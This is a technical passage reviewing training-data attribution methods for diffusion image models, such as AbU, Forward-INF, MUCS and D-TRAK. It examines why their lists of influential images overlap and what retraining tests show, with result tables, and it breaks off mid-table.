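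On generated faces, NDA's scores predicted the losses of retrained models with a rank correlation of 13.9%, compared with 3.0% for CLIP and 16.8% for D-TRAK. For each of 60 generated faces, Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 top-ranked training images and retrained the model. The regenerated faces differed from the originals by a median pixel distance of 14.4 for NDA, 13.2 for D-TRAK and 10.3 for CLIP. However, each list covered a fifth of the 5,000 training images, so most lists could have included the same central faces.

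Zhao and colleagues don't report overlap or hub counts, but there are reasons to expect some hubs. The weights are Gaussian, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) found that Gaussian similarity produces hubs as the number of dimensions grows. A colour patch 21 pixels wide has 1,323 dimensions. The weights for each output patch add up to 1, which limits the total credit for that patch but not how often the same training image receives credit. A photograph with a large plain background has many patches that match plain areas in almost any output, so it could receive credit for generated images of a truck and a frog without resembling either.

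## Unlearning a generated image and the list it produces

Unlearning-based methods also return overlapping lists, and one of them, AbU, had by far the highest overlap in Serrà and colleagues' comparison. These methods make the model unlearn a generated image, then check which training images it performs worse on. This reverses the counterfactual definition of influence, under which one removes each training image and checks the output.

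### Whether influence works both ways

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, set out the assumption behind the reversal. They propose that two effects are correlated across training images:

- how much the loss on the output changes when training image i joins the training set
- how much the loss on training image i changes when the output joins the training set

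Influence functions make the two effects equal. The first is proportional to g(output)ᵀH⁻¹g(i) and the second to g(i)ᵀH⁻¹g(output), and these are the same number because H is symmetric. This argument only covers small changes to a model at the minimum of its loss, so Ko and colleagues also measured both effects by retraining classifiers:

| Classifier | Correlation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
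|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single images | ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, single images | rank | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network, groups of images | ordinary | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Small neural network, groups of images | rank | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The rank correlations matter more for top-k lists. Ko and colleagues think these correlations are lower for logistic regression because many images have nearly tied scores.

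The correlation in the neural network results shows that both directions can detect bad labels, but it is weaker evidence that they would rank ordinary photographs in the same order for one generated truck. Randomness in training hid the effect of single images, so the experiment used 30 groups of training images and mislabelled between 0% and 100% of each group. Groups full of wrong labels would produce this correlation because they would harm a model's performance on almost any correctly labelled test set, and training on that test set would make the model worse at reproducing the wrong labels.

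In these experiments, Ko and colleagues also added test images to the training set instead of unlearning them. In a further test with the same kind of groups, they found correlations of at least 0.9 between the effect of adding the images and the scores from unlearning them. They did not measure either correlation in a diffusion model.

Serrà and colleagues cite both Ko and colleagues and Wang and colleagues for an empirical correlation between the effects of unlearning a training image and unlearning the generated image. Wang and colleagues did not measure this correlation, but their retraining test on a diffusion model supports unlearning the generated image instead. When they retrained without the 500 COCO images that AbU ranked highest for an output, the loss on that output rose, on average, as much as it did after removing about 57,500 random images, nearly half the dataset.

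### Forward-INF: plain gradient ascent

Ko and colleagues' method, Forward-INF, is the simplest of the three:

1. Copy the trained model and compute the gradient of its loss on the output.
2. Move the weights a short way along this gradient, which raises the loss, and repeat for a few steps.
3. Score each training image by its loss after unlearning minus its loss before.

The method computes gradients only for the generated image. For each training image, it computes only a loss, which is much faster. Ko and colleagues found that, for one image classifier, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as computing a loss.

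The method could also train further on the generated image and look for training images whose loss falls. But a well-trained model already fits typical outputs well, so its gradients on them are small and further training changes little. Gradient ascent produces larger differences, although the two versions performed about equally well in practice.

Ko and colleagues tested Forward-INF on diffusion models in a case where the answer was known. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on images of one kind of object, generated new pictures of it, and then unlearned those pictures. In all 20 trials, Forward-INF ranked a fine-tuning image first among up to 20,000 candidates. This was a fairly easy test, because the model had just learned the fine-tuning images. It also doesn't measure whether influential images overlap, because each object's pictures came from a separately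 fine-tuned model and the results included only the top-ranked image.

Forward-INF does nothing to protect the rest of what the model has learned. Ko and colleagues left catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys unrelated abilities, to future work.

### AbU: ascent limited by Fisher information

AbU, short for Attribution by Unlearning, is Wang and colleagues' method. It tries to raise the loss on the output while keeping the total loss on the N training images low. Evaluating all those images at every step would be slow, so the method approximates their total loss with a penalty on moving the weights:

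objective = −loss on the output + (N/2) · (θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the new set, and F is the Fisher information matrix. AbU keeps only the diagonal of F, which holds one number per weight: the average squared gradient over the training images. A large value means that the training images are sensitive to that weight. Minimising the objective leads to this update:

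θ ← θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ · g(output)

The inverse of F makes sensitive weights move less. If two weights have the same gradient on the output but F is 0.01 for one and 0.0001 for the other, the second moves 100 times as far. A single step was enough on COCO. AbU also changes only the weights that connect the caption to parts of the image.

When the unlearning step is very small, a training image's loss rises in proportion to g(i)ᵀF⁻¹g(output). This is an influence-function score with F in place of H, so AbU can have the same bias towards training images with large gradients.

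Wang and colleagues tested whether the penalty was necessary. When they used gradient ascent without it to choose 500 images, removing those images raised the loss on the output no more than removing random images did. With the penalty, the method worked even when it could change every weight.

They also unlearned 40 generated images and regenerated 99 others from unrelated captions. The other images should have changed as little as possible:

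| Unlearning method | Change in the target image | Change in other images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Fisher penalty, all weights | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| AbU | 0.093 | 0.022 |

The numbers are mean squared differences between pixels. AbU changed the unrelated images the least, but not by zero. The version with a penalty on all the weights changed them more than plain ascent did, yet it was much better at finding influential training images. Damage to unrelated images therefore doesn't reliably show how well a method attributes.

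AbU's diagonal F has a weakness: it ignores interactions between weights. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with an approximation that includes some of these interactions, and the results improved. This version, AbU+, takes about two hours per output on 100,000 training images.

### MUCS: unlearning while continuing to train

MUCS, from Serrà and colleagues, protects the model's other abilities by continuing to train it on real training images during unlearning. Each step reduces a combined loss:

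combined loss = average loss on training images − 0.2 · average of min(loss on the output, untrained loss)

The first term preserves what the model has learned from the training set, while the second raises its loss on the output. The untrained loss, which is the average loss of the same network with random weights, acts as a cap. Once the loss on the output exceeds it for a particular draw of noise, raising the loss further has no benefit, so that draw stops affecting the weights.

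Unlearning stops when the capped average reaches 95% of the untrained loss, so the number of steps varies by output, with an average of 109 on COCO. By then, the model handles the output almost as badly as an untrained model would. This change is far larger than the tiny step that the influence-function argument assumes, so the evidence for MUCS has to come from retraining tests.

MUCS scores a training image by comparing its losses before and after unlearning:

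score = average of (loss after − loss before) / (loss after + loss before + 0.001)

The average covers 100 draws, each a noise level and a noise field. MUCS uses the same draws for every training image, before and after unlearning. The noise levels come from the schedule used to generate images, except for its last 30%, which affects only fine detail.

Dividing by the sum of the two losses makes the change relative. If one image's loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, subtraction alone gives both a score of 0.1, while the normalised scores are 0.33 and 0.09. This should keep images that always have high losses from dominating the lists. It could also favour images with very low losses, because even a small change is large relative to their loss.

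### How general damage could produce overlap

If unlearning a generated image harms the model generally, the training images it forgets most easily could appear on many lists, whichever image it unlearned. None of these studies has tested this inference.

Suppose unlearning moves the weights by a vector d. The loss on training image i then changes by approximately:

g(i)ᵀd + ½ · dᵀH(i)d

H(i) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that image alone. The first term depends on whether the movement goes against what the model learned from the image, so it can distinguish a truck from a frog. The second term measures how sharply the image's loss curves along the movement. It can be large for an unrelated image if denoising that image depends on the precise values of many weights.

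Doubling the size of the movement doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Take a truck photograph and an unrelated, easily disturbed image, and let s be the size of the movement when the model unlearns a generated truck:

| | Change in loss | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck photograph | s + 0.1s² | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Easily disturbed image | 0.1s + s² | 0.30 | 4.2 |

The truck photograph ranks first when the movement is smaller, but the easily disturbed image ranks first when it is larger. If a frog photograph responds the same way to unlearning a generated frog, the easily disturbed image would top both lists.

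Images with few similar neighbours in the training set are likely candidates. Ko and colleagues used Forward-INF to find mislabelled photographs in a classifier's training set. They suggest that it worked because little else in the data supported those labels, so the losses on those photographs were prone to large changes. But that experiment measured each image's influence on itself, so it doesn't show that unlearning other images would change the losses on the same photographs.

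General damage alone doesn't easily explain why AbU's lists overlapped more than Forward-INF's, since AbU has a penalty meant to prevent damage. The penalty may add to the overlap. For any output, F⁻¹ magnifies movement in the weights that matter least to the training set as a whole, and a few unusual images may depend on those weights.

Noise in the loss measurements is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues calculate the training images' original losses once and store them, and Serrà and colleagues report that earlier unlearning methods did not use consistent noise. If an image's stored loss was measured with easy noise, its loss would appear to rise after every round of unlearning. If the scores contained only such noise, equally variable before and after unlearning, with new draws for each output, the shared stored losses would give two outputs' scores a correlation of 0.5. In the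 common-term model of attribution scores, that correlation produces an overlap of about 17% for lists of 2% of the training set.

### What the MUCS ablations measure

Serrà and colleagues changed parts of MUCS one at a time and repeated the retraining test on COCO. Several of the changes affect how much the model unlearns or how the method compares losses:

| Version of MUCS | Average AUC | Change |
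|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.757 | |
| Weight on unlearning reduced from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.733 | −3.2% |
| Weight on unlearning increased to 0.3 | 0.735 | −2.9% |
| No cap, always 109 steps | 0.725 | −4.2% |
| Plain subtraction of losses | 0.714 | −5.7% |
| Inconsistent noise | 0.614 | −19.0% |

These numbers measure attribution quality, not overlap. Serrà and colleagues don't report how much the altered versions' lists overlapped, and a less accurate method can produce either more or less overlap.

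Inconsistent noise had the clearest effect, removing more than half of the method's advantage over random selection. Whether it also increased overlap depends on how the method draws the noise. Reusing each training image's noisy original loss for every generated image would make the lists more alike, while redrawing all the noise for each generated image would make them more random.

The smaller differences are uncertain. On COCO, MUCS led the next best method by 0.043 on one of the four similarity measures, but that lead wasn't statistically significant. The version without a cap used the complete method's average number of steps, so it tests whether adapting the amount of unlearning to each output helps, but not whether more unlearning causes more damage.

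### A test for a shared part of the scores

A more direct test would use centring, one of the corrections for hubs, to remove the part of each training image's score that is common to all outputs, then check how much overlap remains:

1. Unlearn several hundred varied outputs one at a time, starting from the same model each time, and score every training image.
2. For each output, subtract the mean of its scores and divide by their standard deviation, so that outputs with stronger unlearning don't dominate.
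3. Subtract each training image's average score over a set of reference outputs from its scores for a separate set of test outputs.
4. Make top-k lists from the scores before and after subtraction, and compare both overlaps with chance.

The reference and test outputs need to be different, because subtracting an average that includes the test outputs would make their remaining scores slightly negatively correlated, which could push the overlap below chance. The test needs no retraining, but at MUCS's speed on CIFAR-10, 300 outputs would take nearly five days on one GPU.

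Comparing the scores themselves would also help, since overlap depends on the choice of k. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) uses the average absolute correlation between the scores for different outputs. In a model that generates music, this correlation was 0.02 for the most accurate of four gradient-based methods and 0.13 for the least accurate.

The closest precedent for the subtraction also comes from music. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored training clips with gradient-based methods on four models, then subtracted each clip's average score over 480 outputs. The averages accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, against 0.2% expected by chance. For two of the methods, they then removed the 3,000 clips with the highest averages and fine-tuned the original models again. The new models assigned lower probability to the outputs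 in general than models fine-tuned without 3,000 random clips.

At least some of the shared part was therefore real influence, which subtraction would have hidden. So if subtraction reduced the overlap in an image model, that would show that the scores had a common part, but not that general damage caused it. Checking for damage would require a control that unlearns nothing, such as moving the weights the same distance in random directions. If the training images this control harmed most were mostly the ones shared between the unlearning lists, general damage would be a likely explanation.

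## Overlap in nine methods tested on the same models

Serrà and colleagues ran AbU and other unlearning methods on the same models as gradient and similarity methods, so the resulting lists can be compared directly. They compared eight attribution methods, with random selection as a ninth, on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 and MS COCO. For each dataset, they trained six models from different random seeds and generated 20 outputs with each. They then used each method to select the most influential 2% of the training images for each output.

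Overlap is the average over all pairs of outputs, and accuracy comes from the joint version of the retraining test, which removes all 20 lists of a run together. The AUCs below cover 120 outputs per dataset and are averages over four measures of image similarity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 overlap | CIFAR-10 AUC | ArtBench-10 overlap | ArtBench-10 AUC | MS COCO overlap | MS COCO AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
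| Random | 2.0% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| Condition matching | 2.0% | 0.566 | 1.9% | 0.549 | 2.5% | 0.629 |
| CLIP | 5.9% | 0.660 | 6.5% | 0.654 | 4.1% | 0.716 |
| DINO | 6.0% | 0.630 | 6.1% | 0.576 | 3.4% | 0.720 |
| D-TRAK | 3.6% | 0.702 | 2.6% | 0.748 | 3.8% | 0.713 |
| DAS | 3.9% | 0.786 | 2.1% | 0.762 | 2.3% | 0.715 |
| Forward-INF | 10.9% | 0.539 | 2.9% | 0.642 | 3.0% | 0.624 |
| AbU | 32.0% | 0.548 | 39.6% | 0.510 | 25.9% | 0.531 |
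| MUCS | 2.7% | 0.897 | 3.0% | 0.843 | 4.2% | 0.757 |

Condition matching scores a training image by how closely its class label or caption matches the output's.

Serrà and colleagues call the overlaps relatively low and close to random choice, which is fair for most of the methods. CLIP and DINO reach about three times the chance level at most, and D-TRAK, DAS and MUCS about twice. AbU is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss. Its overlap is 13 to 20 times the chance level, and on ArtBench-10, two of its lists typically had about 395 of their 998 images in common.

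### Overlap and accuracy

AbU, the method with the most overlap, was also one of the least accurate. It ranked last in accuracy on ArtBench-10 and MS COCO. On CIFAR-10, only Forward-INF was less accurate, and it had the second-highest overlap there. MUCS was the most accurate method on every dataset, and its overlap never exceeded 4.2%.

Low overlap is a much weaker sign of good attribution. Condition matching had close to chance overlap on all three datasets, but its AUC was only 0.549 to 0.629. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between overlap and AUC, calculated from the published figures, is −0.60 on CIFAR-10, −0.26 on ArtBench-10 and +0.07 on MS COCO. None is statistically significant, which with so few methods would take a correlation stronger than about 0.74. On MS COCO, MUCS was the most accurate method and also had the highest overlap after AbU, although CLIP was practically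 level with it. Overlap might therefore reveal a failure as severe as AbU's, but it can't rank the other methods.

Small differences in AUC don't mean much either. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with new models and outputs, CLIP's average fell from 0.660 to 0.613 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.654 to 0.590 on ArtBench-10. They left out the methods with the most overlap, which are AbU, Forward-INF and condition matching.

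The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. *GUDA* (2026) compares attribution scores with the effect of retraining without a whole group of training images, such as a class. A CLIP-based method identified the same most influential group as retraining in 66.2% of cases, and D-TRAK did so in 60.9%. In Serrà and colleagues' test, however, D-TRAK did better than CLIP on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10.

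### AbU in its original paper

AbU did far better when its inventors tested it. Wang and colleagues also used MS COCO, but with a different model, and they retrained separately for each output, so overlap between lists could not affect the result. The table gives the average change in an output after retraining without the 500 or 4,000 images that each method ranked highest:

| Images removed, chosen by | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel change, 500 removed | Pixel change, 4,000 removed |
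|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| AbU | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Losses are in thousandths, and pixel changes are mean squared differences in hundredths. AbU's lead over D-TRAK in loss is within the margin of error, while D-TRAK's lead in pixel change is larger. So AbU did about as well as D-TRAK in this test, but in Serrà and colleagues' test on the same dataset, AbU's AUC was 0.531 and D-TRAK's was 0.713.

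Part of the difference may come from the new implementation. Serrà and colleagues tuned D-TRAK and DAS on each dataset, but AbU and Forward-INF only on CIFAR-10. AbU's settings don't transfer easily. Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 when they changed only the weights that connect the caption to the image, and 0.0005 when they changed all the weights. For fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, they needed 100 unlearning steps to get good results, compared with one step on MS COCO.

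The models also differed. Wang and colleagues got their best results by changing only those caption weights, which Serrà and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lacks because it doesn't use captions. This difference can't fully explain AbU's poor results, because the version that changes all the weights still clearly beat random removal in the original test. The tuning can't fully explain them either, because AbU also did badly on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Serrà and colleagues tuned it.

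One of Wang and colleagues' checks gives indirect evidence about overlap, which they didn't measure. After retraining without the images on one output's list, they also generated 99 pictures from unrelated captions. The average pixel change in these pictures was 0.041, whether the list had 500 images or 4,000, which is about how much their main outputs changed after random removal. If the original lists had shared a large set of images with real influence on every output, the unrelated pictures should have changed more. The lists could still have shared images with no influence, since removing those wouldn't have changed the unrelated pictures.

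The very high overlap is therefore a result for one implementation of AbU on one type of model. It may not apply to the original implementation.

### How far the methods agree with each other

Serrà and colleagues also compared the lists that different methods produced for the same output. They report this only for ArtBench-10, where two unrelated lists would share 2% by chance:

| Pair of methods | Shared images |
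|---|---|
| D-TRAK and DAS | 60.7% |
| D-TRAK and MUCS | 36.0% |
| DAS and MUCS | 32.5% |
| CLIP and DINO | 28.2% |
| CLIP and MUCS | 19.9% |
| Forward-INF and MUCS | 8.5% |
| AbU and Forward-INF | 8.0% |
| AbU and D-TRAK | 6.9% |
| AbU and MUCS | 6.3% |
| AbU and CLIP | 2.9% |
| AbU and DINO | 2.4% |

MUCS agrees with the two gradient methods, D-TRAK and DAS, about four times as much as with the other unlearning methods. These three methods are also the most accurate on this dataset. For each of them, the lists for different outputs overlap by 3.0% or less, so their agreement must depend on the output and can't come from ranking the same few images highly every time. D-TRAK and DAS share much of their procedure, which probably accounts for some of the 60.7% agreement between them. Their agreement with MUCS is better evidence that the lists are right, because MUCS scores training images without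 computing their gradients.

The figures for condition matching reveal something else about the lists. On ArtBench-10, it apparently picks its 2% at random from the tenth of the training set in the output's style, so it lists about one in five images of the right style. A method that listed only images in the output's style would therefore share about 20% of its list with condition matching. Dividing the published figures by 20% gives an estimate of how much of each method's list is in the output's style:

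| Method | Shared with condition matching | Estimated share in the output's style |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0% | 10% |
| AbU | 4.2% | 21% |
| DINO | 6.3% | 32% |
| CLIP | 8.1% | 41% |
| MUCS | 10.3% | 52% |
| D-TRAK | 13.4% | 67% |
| DAS | 16.2% | 81% |
| Forward-INF | 17.4% | 87% |

By this estimate, about half of the images on MUCS's lists come from other styles, yet removing the listed images changed the outputs more than removing those chosen by any other method. Almost all of the images on Forward-INF's lists come from the target style, but the method is much less accurate.

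Forward-INF tends to pick training images in the same style as the output, which may explain why its overlap varies so much between datasets. When it unlearns an output of the ArtBench-10 model, it gives the model that output's style label, so the unlearning may mainly affect images with the same label. The CIFAR-10 model has no labels to limit the effect in this way, and its overlap was 10.9%, compared with 2.9% for ArtBench-10. If this explanation is correct, outputs in the same style could overlap a lot despite the low average on ArtBench-10. Serrà and colleagues don't give separate averages for such pairs.

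They saw the low agreement between methods as a reason to combine them, and added up the rankings from several methods. Combining MUCS with CLIP, DINO and condition matching raised the AUC on MS COCO from 0.757 to 0.801, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.713. Methods can disagree because each finds influential images that the others miss, or because some methods are wrong.

### Testing the proposed causes

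Long gradients aren't enough to produce high overlap, because D-TRAK leaves gradients at their original length and still has little overlap. DAS, which normalises gradients, has less overlap than D-TRAK on MS COCO, by 2.3% to 3.8%, but slightly more on CIFAR-10. Noise levels are also unlikely to be the cause here, because the methods that add noise to training images all used 100 noise samples.

CLIP and DINO have more overlap than the gradient methods on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. Hubs in their similarity spaces would produce this, but so would outputs that look alike. Such hubs don't explain AbU's overlap, however, because the other methods mostly don't list the images that AbU lists repeatedly. AbU's lists share only 2.9% of their images with CLIP's and 2.4% with DINO's, hardly more than chance. Nor can any other method be crediting a large group of images for every ArtBench-10 output,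 because that would raise its own overlap well above the 6.5% maximum in the table.

That leaves causes specific to how AbU unlearns an output or measures losses. If AbU's stored original losses are as noisy as its new ones, that noise could raise the overlap to only about 17%, the level expected from a correlation of 0.5 between the scores for different outputs. AbU's overlaps would require correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so something else must contribute.

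General damage to the model is a plausible cause of the overlap. MUCS, which continues training on real images to limit such damage, has much less overlap than AbU. But MUCS also differs from AbU in its noise, scoring formula and stopping rule, so this comparison can't show which difference reduces the overlap.

### How overlap affects the retraining test

Removing the images on twenty random lists, each covering 2% of the training set, takes out about 33.2% of the set rather than 40%, because some images appear on more than one list. Methods whose lists overlap more usually remove fewer images, so the test compares them with a random removal that is larger than their own.

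Average overlap doesn't determine exactly how much a method removes, but it does set limits. For m lists that each cover a share s of the training set, with average overlap o:

largest share removed = s · (m − (m − 1) · o)

smallest share removed = m · s / (1 + (m − 1) · o)

A method removes the largest share when one core of images is on every list and every other listed image is on only one, and the smallest share when every listed image is on the same number of lists. Serrà and colleagues don't report how many images each method removed, so the following figures for AbU are calculated from their published overlaps. The middle column assumes that all the lists share one core and that the rest of each list is random.

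| Dataset | AbU's overlap | Removed if there is one shared core | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 25% | 6–28% |
| ArtBench-10 | 39.6% | 23% | 5–25% |
| MS COCO | 25.9% | 27% | 7–30% |

All of these are below the 33.2% that random selection removes. The figures for a single core are near the top of each range, so AbU may have removed much less.

CLIP's lists show how much the pattern of overlap can affect the share of images removed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, they removed 20.7% of ArtBench-10 using CLIP's lists. If the overlap was again about 6.5%, they would have removed about 32% with a single core, and the smallest possible share was about 18%. Most of the overlap must then have come from many images that were each on two or three lists. Outputs in the same style could easily produce this pattern, as could hubs at the centres of separate clusters.

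The larger random control lowers AbU's AUC, but probably not by enough to make a good method look poor. Serrà and colleagues also report that the similarity between the original and regenerated outputs fell by an average of 1.7% to 3.8% for AbU and 16.2% to 17.6% for MUCS. Liu and colleagues report a fall of about 2% to 3% for random removal in their own runs. Even if removing a smaller random set had no effect, removing the images AbU listed would still have changed the outputs very little.

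A good method can also do well with fewer removals. Liu and colleagues tested TIDE, their fast embedding method, with lists that each contained 1% of CIFAR-10. Twenty such lists remove at most 20% of the training set, yet the AUC was 0.784, compared with 0.858 for lists of 2%. The random control would also have been smaller.

The test removed all the lists together, so every new model trained without any of the images that AbU had credited for several outputs. The outputs changed about as much as they would have after random removal. This suggests that, in this implementation, most of AbU's shared images probably had little influence on the outputs and the overlap was probably mainly an artefact. Repeating the test with a random control that removes exactly as many distinct images as AbU does could confirm this.

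## When the same training images really affect many outputs

A training image can appear on many outputs' lists of influential images because it helped the model generate many different pictures, although the overlap between AbU's lists in Serrà and colleagues' tests was probably an artefact. The evidence that training images affect many outputs is much better for groups of similar images than for single images.

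### Sources that several outputs have in common

A model that has memorised a training image can reproduce it from many different seeds, so all of those outputs have the same source. Georgiev and colleagues describe memorisation as a special case of attribution, in which a few nearly identical training images are responsible for an output. They note that the developers of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, significantly reduced memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. The duplicates as a group therefore influenced what the model generated. Memorisation can explain overlap between outputs that copy the same picture, but not overlap between unrelated outputs, such as a truck and a frog.

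A few training images may also be the only source for some kind of picture. In *DMin*, Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024) fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on 9,288 captioned images, only 40 of which showed Lego sets. In the largest model, about 58% of the five top-ranked training images for a generated Lego picture came from those 40. Even if the Lego images in each list were picked at random from the 40, two such lists would overlap by about 4%, compared with 0.05% for lists drawn at random from all 9,288 images. An accurate method should produce this kind of overlap. However, Lin, Lao and Zhao considered the models too large to retrain without the Lego images, so they inferred influence from the subject of the pictures.

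Their results also show that long gradients can hide a rare source. With an older version of Stable Diffusion and unnormalised gradients, none of the top five training images for generated Lego pictures came from the Lego training set. Normalising the gradients raised the share to 56%.

In a small training set, each image is a larger share of the data, so it can affect more outputs. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, retrained models on random halves of their data. The probability of generating a given picture was almost the same whichever half they removed, but only when the training set was large enough. A uniform dataset could have a similar effect to a small one. If every training image is a centred portrait, almost any of them could help the model learn the general shape of a face.

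Some training images may influence the layout or colours of many outputs, whatever the subject. Georgiev and colleagues tested how well attribution scores predicted the behaviour of models retrained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Near the start of generation, when the picture is mostly noise, comparing pixels predicted this about as well as their gradient-based method. Pixel similarity depends heavily on brightness, colour and the position of large shapes. A photograph with a white background could therefore help in the early steps of generating both a truck and a frog.

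A training image's influence can also reverse during generation. When one model generated a red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest influence score early on and the lowest later. Scores for the same output were almost uncorrelated between steps 500 or more apart. Averaging these scores over all noise levels could therefore hide a training image that shaped the layout of many outputs.

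Colour and shape may not always depend mainly on the early steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, trained a model on small pictures of red and blue circles and triangles. Between steps 300 and 100, close to the finished picture, the model's internal responses best distinguished training images with the right colour or shape. Measurements of internal responses don't show what would happen if the training images were missing.

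### The "generally influential" photographs in CelebA

Dai and Gifford looked for the ten most influential CelebA photographs for each of ten generated faces. Some photographs appeared on several lists, and they called these "generally influential". Ten random lists of this length would almost never share a photograph, because the expected number of shared entries over all 45 pairs of lists is 0.02. Chance therefore doesn't explain the overlap, but the shared photographs may not have actually influenced the generated faces.

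The method averages the predictions of an ensemble of 24 models, and it removes a photograph by dropping the models that trained on it. Each photograph has a different random code of 24 ones and zeros, with the same number of ones in every code. Each model trains on the photographs whose codes have a one at that model's position.

Generating every face again for each of the 202,599 photographs would have taken too long, so the search of the whole dataset used an approximation. It treats the generated face as a function of the weight given to each model in the average. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each pixel changes as each of those weights changes. The effect of removing a photograph is then:

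change in the face ≈ J · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ gives all 24 models equal weight, while w gives no weight to the dropped models and equal weight to the rest. The photograph's influence is the length of the resulting vector. Dai and Gifford compared the approximation with actual removal for 64 generated faces, with eight removals per face. The approximation did better than a simpler shortcut.

The formula gives a reason to doubt the lists. For any one face, J is the same for every photograph, so a photograph's score depends only on its random code. Suppose every code has twelve ones, as the theoretical analysis assumes. Two photographs with opposite codes would then get identical scores for any given face, whatever the photographs showed, because their w − w₀ vectors would have the same length and opposite directions. If two codes differed in only two positions, their vectors would have a cosine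 of 0.83, so the photographs would usually get similar scores.

If a few of the 24 models generate unusual faces, photographs whose codes group those models together could be on the lists for many outputs. A photograph's own influence contributes to the difference between two groups of twelve models, but if each model trained on about 100,000 photographs, most of that difference must have other causes. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they can guarantee only that the remaining models never saw the photograph, and that dropping models may have other effects.

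Such side effects were large in a test on MNIST. Dai and Gifford trained seven models on different combinations of seven digits, with each digit in three combinations. Dropping the models trained on the generated digit changed the output to a different digit 93% of the time, and dropping the models trained on some other digit still did so 43% of the time. Removing all the images of a digit clearly matters, but the CelebA lists are weak evidence that single photographs influence many faces. The side effects should be smaller with 24 models, though one photograph also has far less influence than a whole class.

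Dai and Gifford also show the CelebA lists after filtering. They removed every photograph that appeared on more than one list, refilled the lists with the next-ranked photographs, and repeated this until no photograph appeared twice. Because this procedure removes all overlap, we can't use the filtered lists to tell whether the original overlap was false. A photograph that helped generate two faces with glasses would disappear from both lists. Adding more faces would remove more photographs, and if two outputs had identical rankings, the filter would eventually remove the whole training set.

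### What seed consistency implies

Seed consistency is strong evidence against single images having a large influence, since it persisted even when Serrà and colleagues randomly removed 40% of the training images. Georgiev and colleagues also found that different published versions of Stable Diffusion generated much more similar pictures when they used the same seed than when they used different seeds.

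Diffusion models trained on separate subsets of a dataset, with no images in common, can also generate near-identical pictures from the same seed if the subsets are large enough (Kadkhodaie et al., 2024, as reported by Mlodozeniec et al.). If two such models generate the same truck, the truck can't depend on any photograph that only one of them was trained on. The influence on the truck must be spread over many images that can replace one another.

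Such small effects are hard to measure, even by retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed different random halves of the training set and averaged the loss on each output over several retrained models. They checked how well one further retrained model predicted which removals would raise the loss most. The rank correlation was 50% for a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, 41% for all of CIFAR-10 and 21% for ArtBench. Removing a single image has a far smaller effect than removing half the data, as they did, so the exact order of neighbouring images on a list is probably mostly noise.

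Attribution lists still contain useful information, because removing the listed images usually changes outputs more than removing random ones. Random removal leaves plenty of images of every kind, while removing the listed images can eliminate a large share of those that support one output.

The broad order of a list also seems to matter. In Wang and colleagues' retraining test, removing the first 500 images on AbU's lists raised the output's loss about 3.5 times as much per image as removing the next 3,500, after subtracting the effect of random removal. A ranking could still put the right images near the top but in mostly the wrong order.

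A shared image could thus be a somewhat arbitrary member of a group that really affects the outputs. For example, ordinary truck photographs may affect most generated trucks, while which of them are listed is a matter of chance. Paying only the creators of the listed photographs would then be unfair to the creators of similar photographs that had just as much influence.

### Removing the images on one output's list

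Several studies have retrained models without the images on a single list, which avoids the problem with removing all the lists together.

Georgiev and colleagues tested 50 outputs each from CIFAR-10 and MS COCO models. For each output, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 top-ranked training images, retrained the model, and used the retrained model only from step 400 to step 300 of generation. Removing the images chosen by their method changed the distribution of finished pictures more than removing those chosen by CLIP or pixel similarity, regardless of how many were removed. In another test, they regenerated 60 outputs from the original seeds using only the retrained models, and again found a substantial effect.

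For each of 60 outputs, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images ranked highest by D-TRAK or TRAK. Removing D-TRAK's images changed the outputs more. For a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the median pixel distance between the original and regenerated pictures was 8.97 with D-TRAK and 5.90 with TRAK. For faces, the medians were 15.07 and 11.02, and the median CLIP similarities were 0.896 and 0.942.

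Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead measured the rise in loss on the original output. Their own method uses influence functions with K-FAC, an approximation of the curvature in each layer. The table gives the average rise in thousandths:

| Images removed, chosen by | CIFAR-10, two classes, 2% removed | CIFAR-10, two classes, 10% removed | CIFAR-10, 2% removed | CIFAR-10, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
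| Random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TRAK | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
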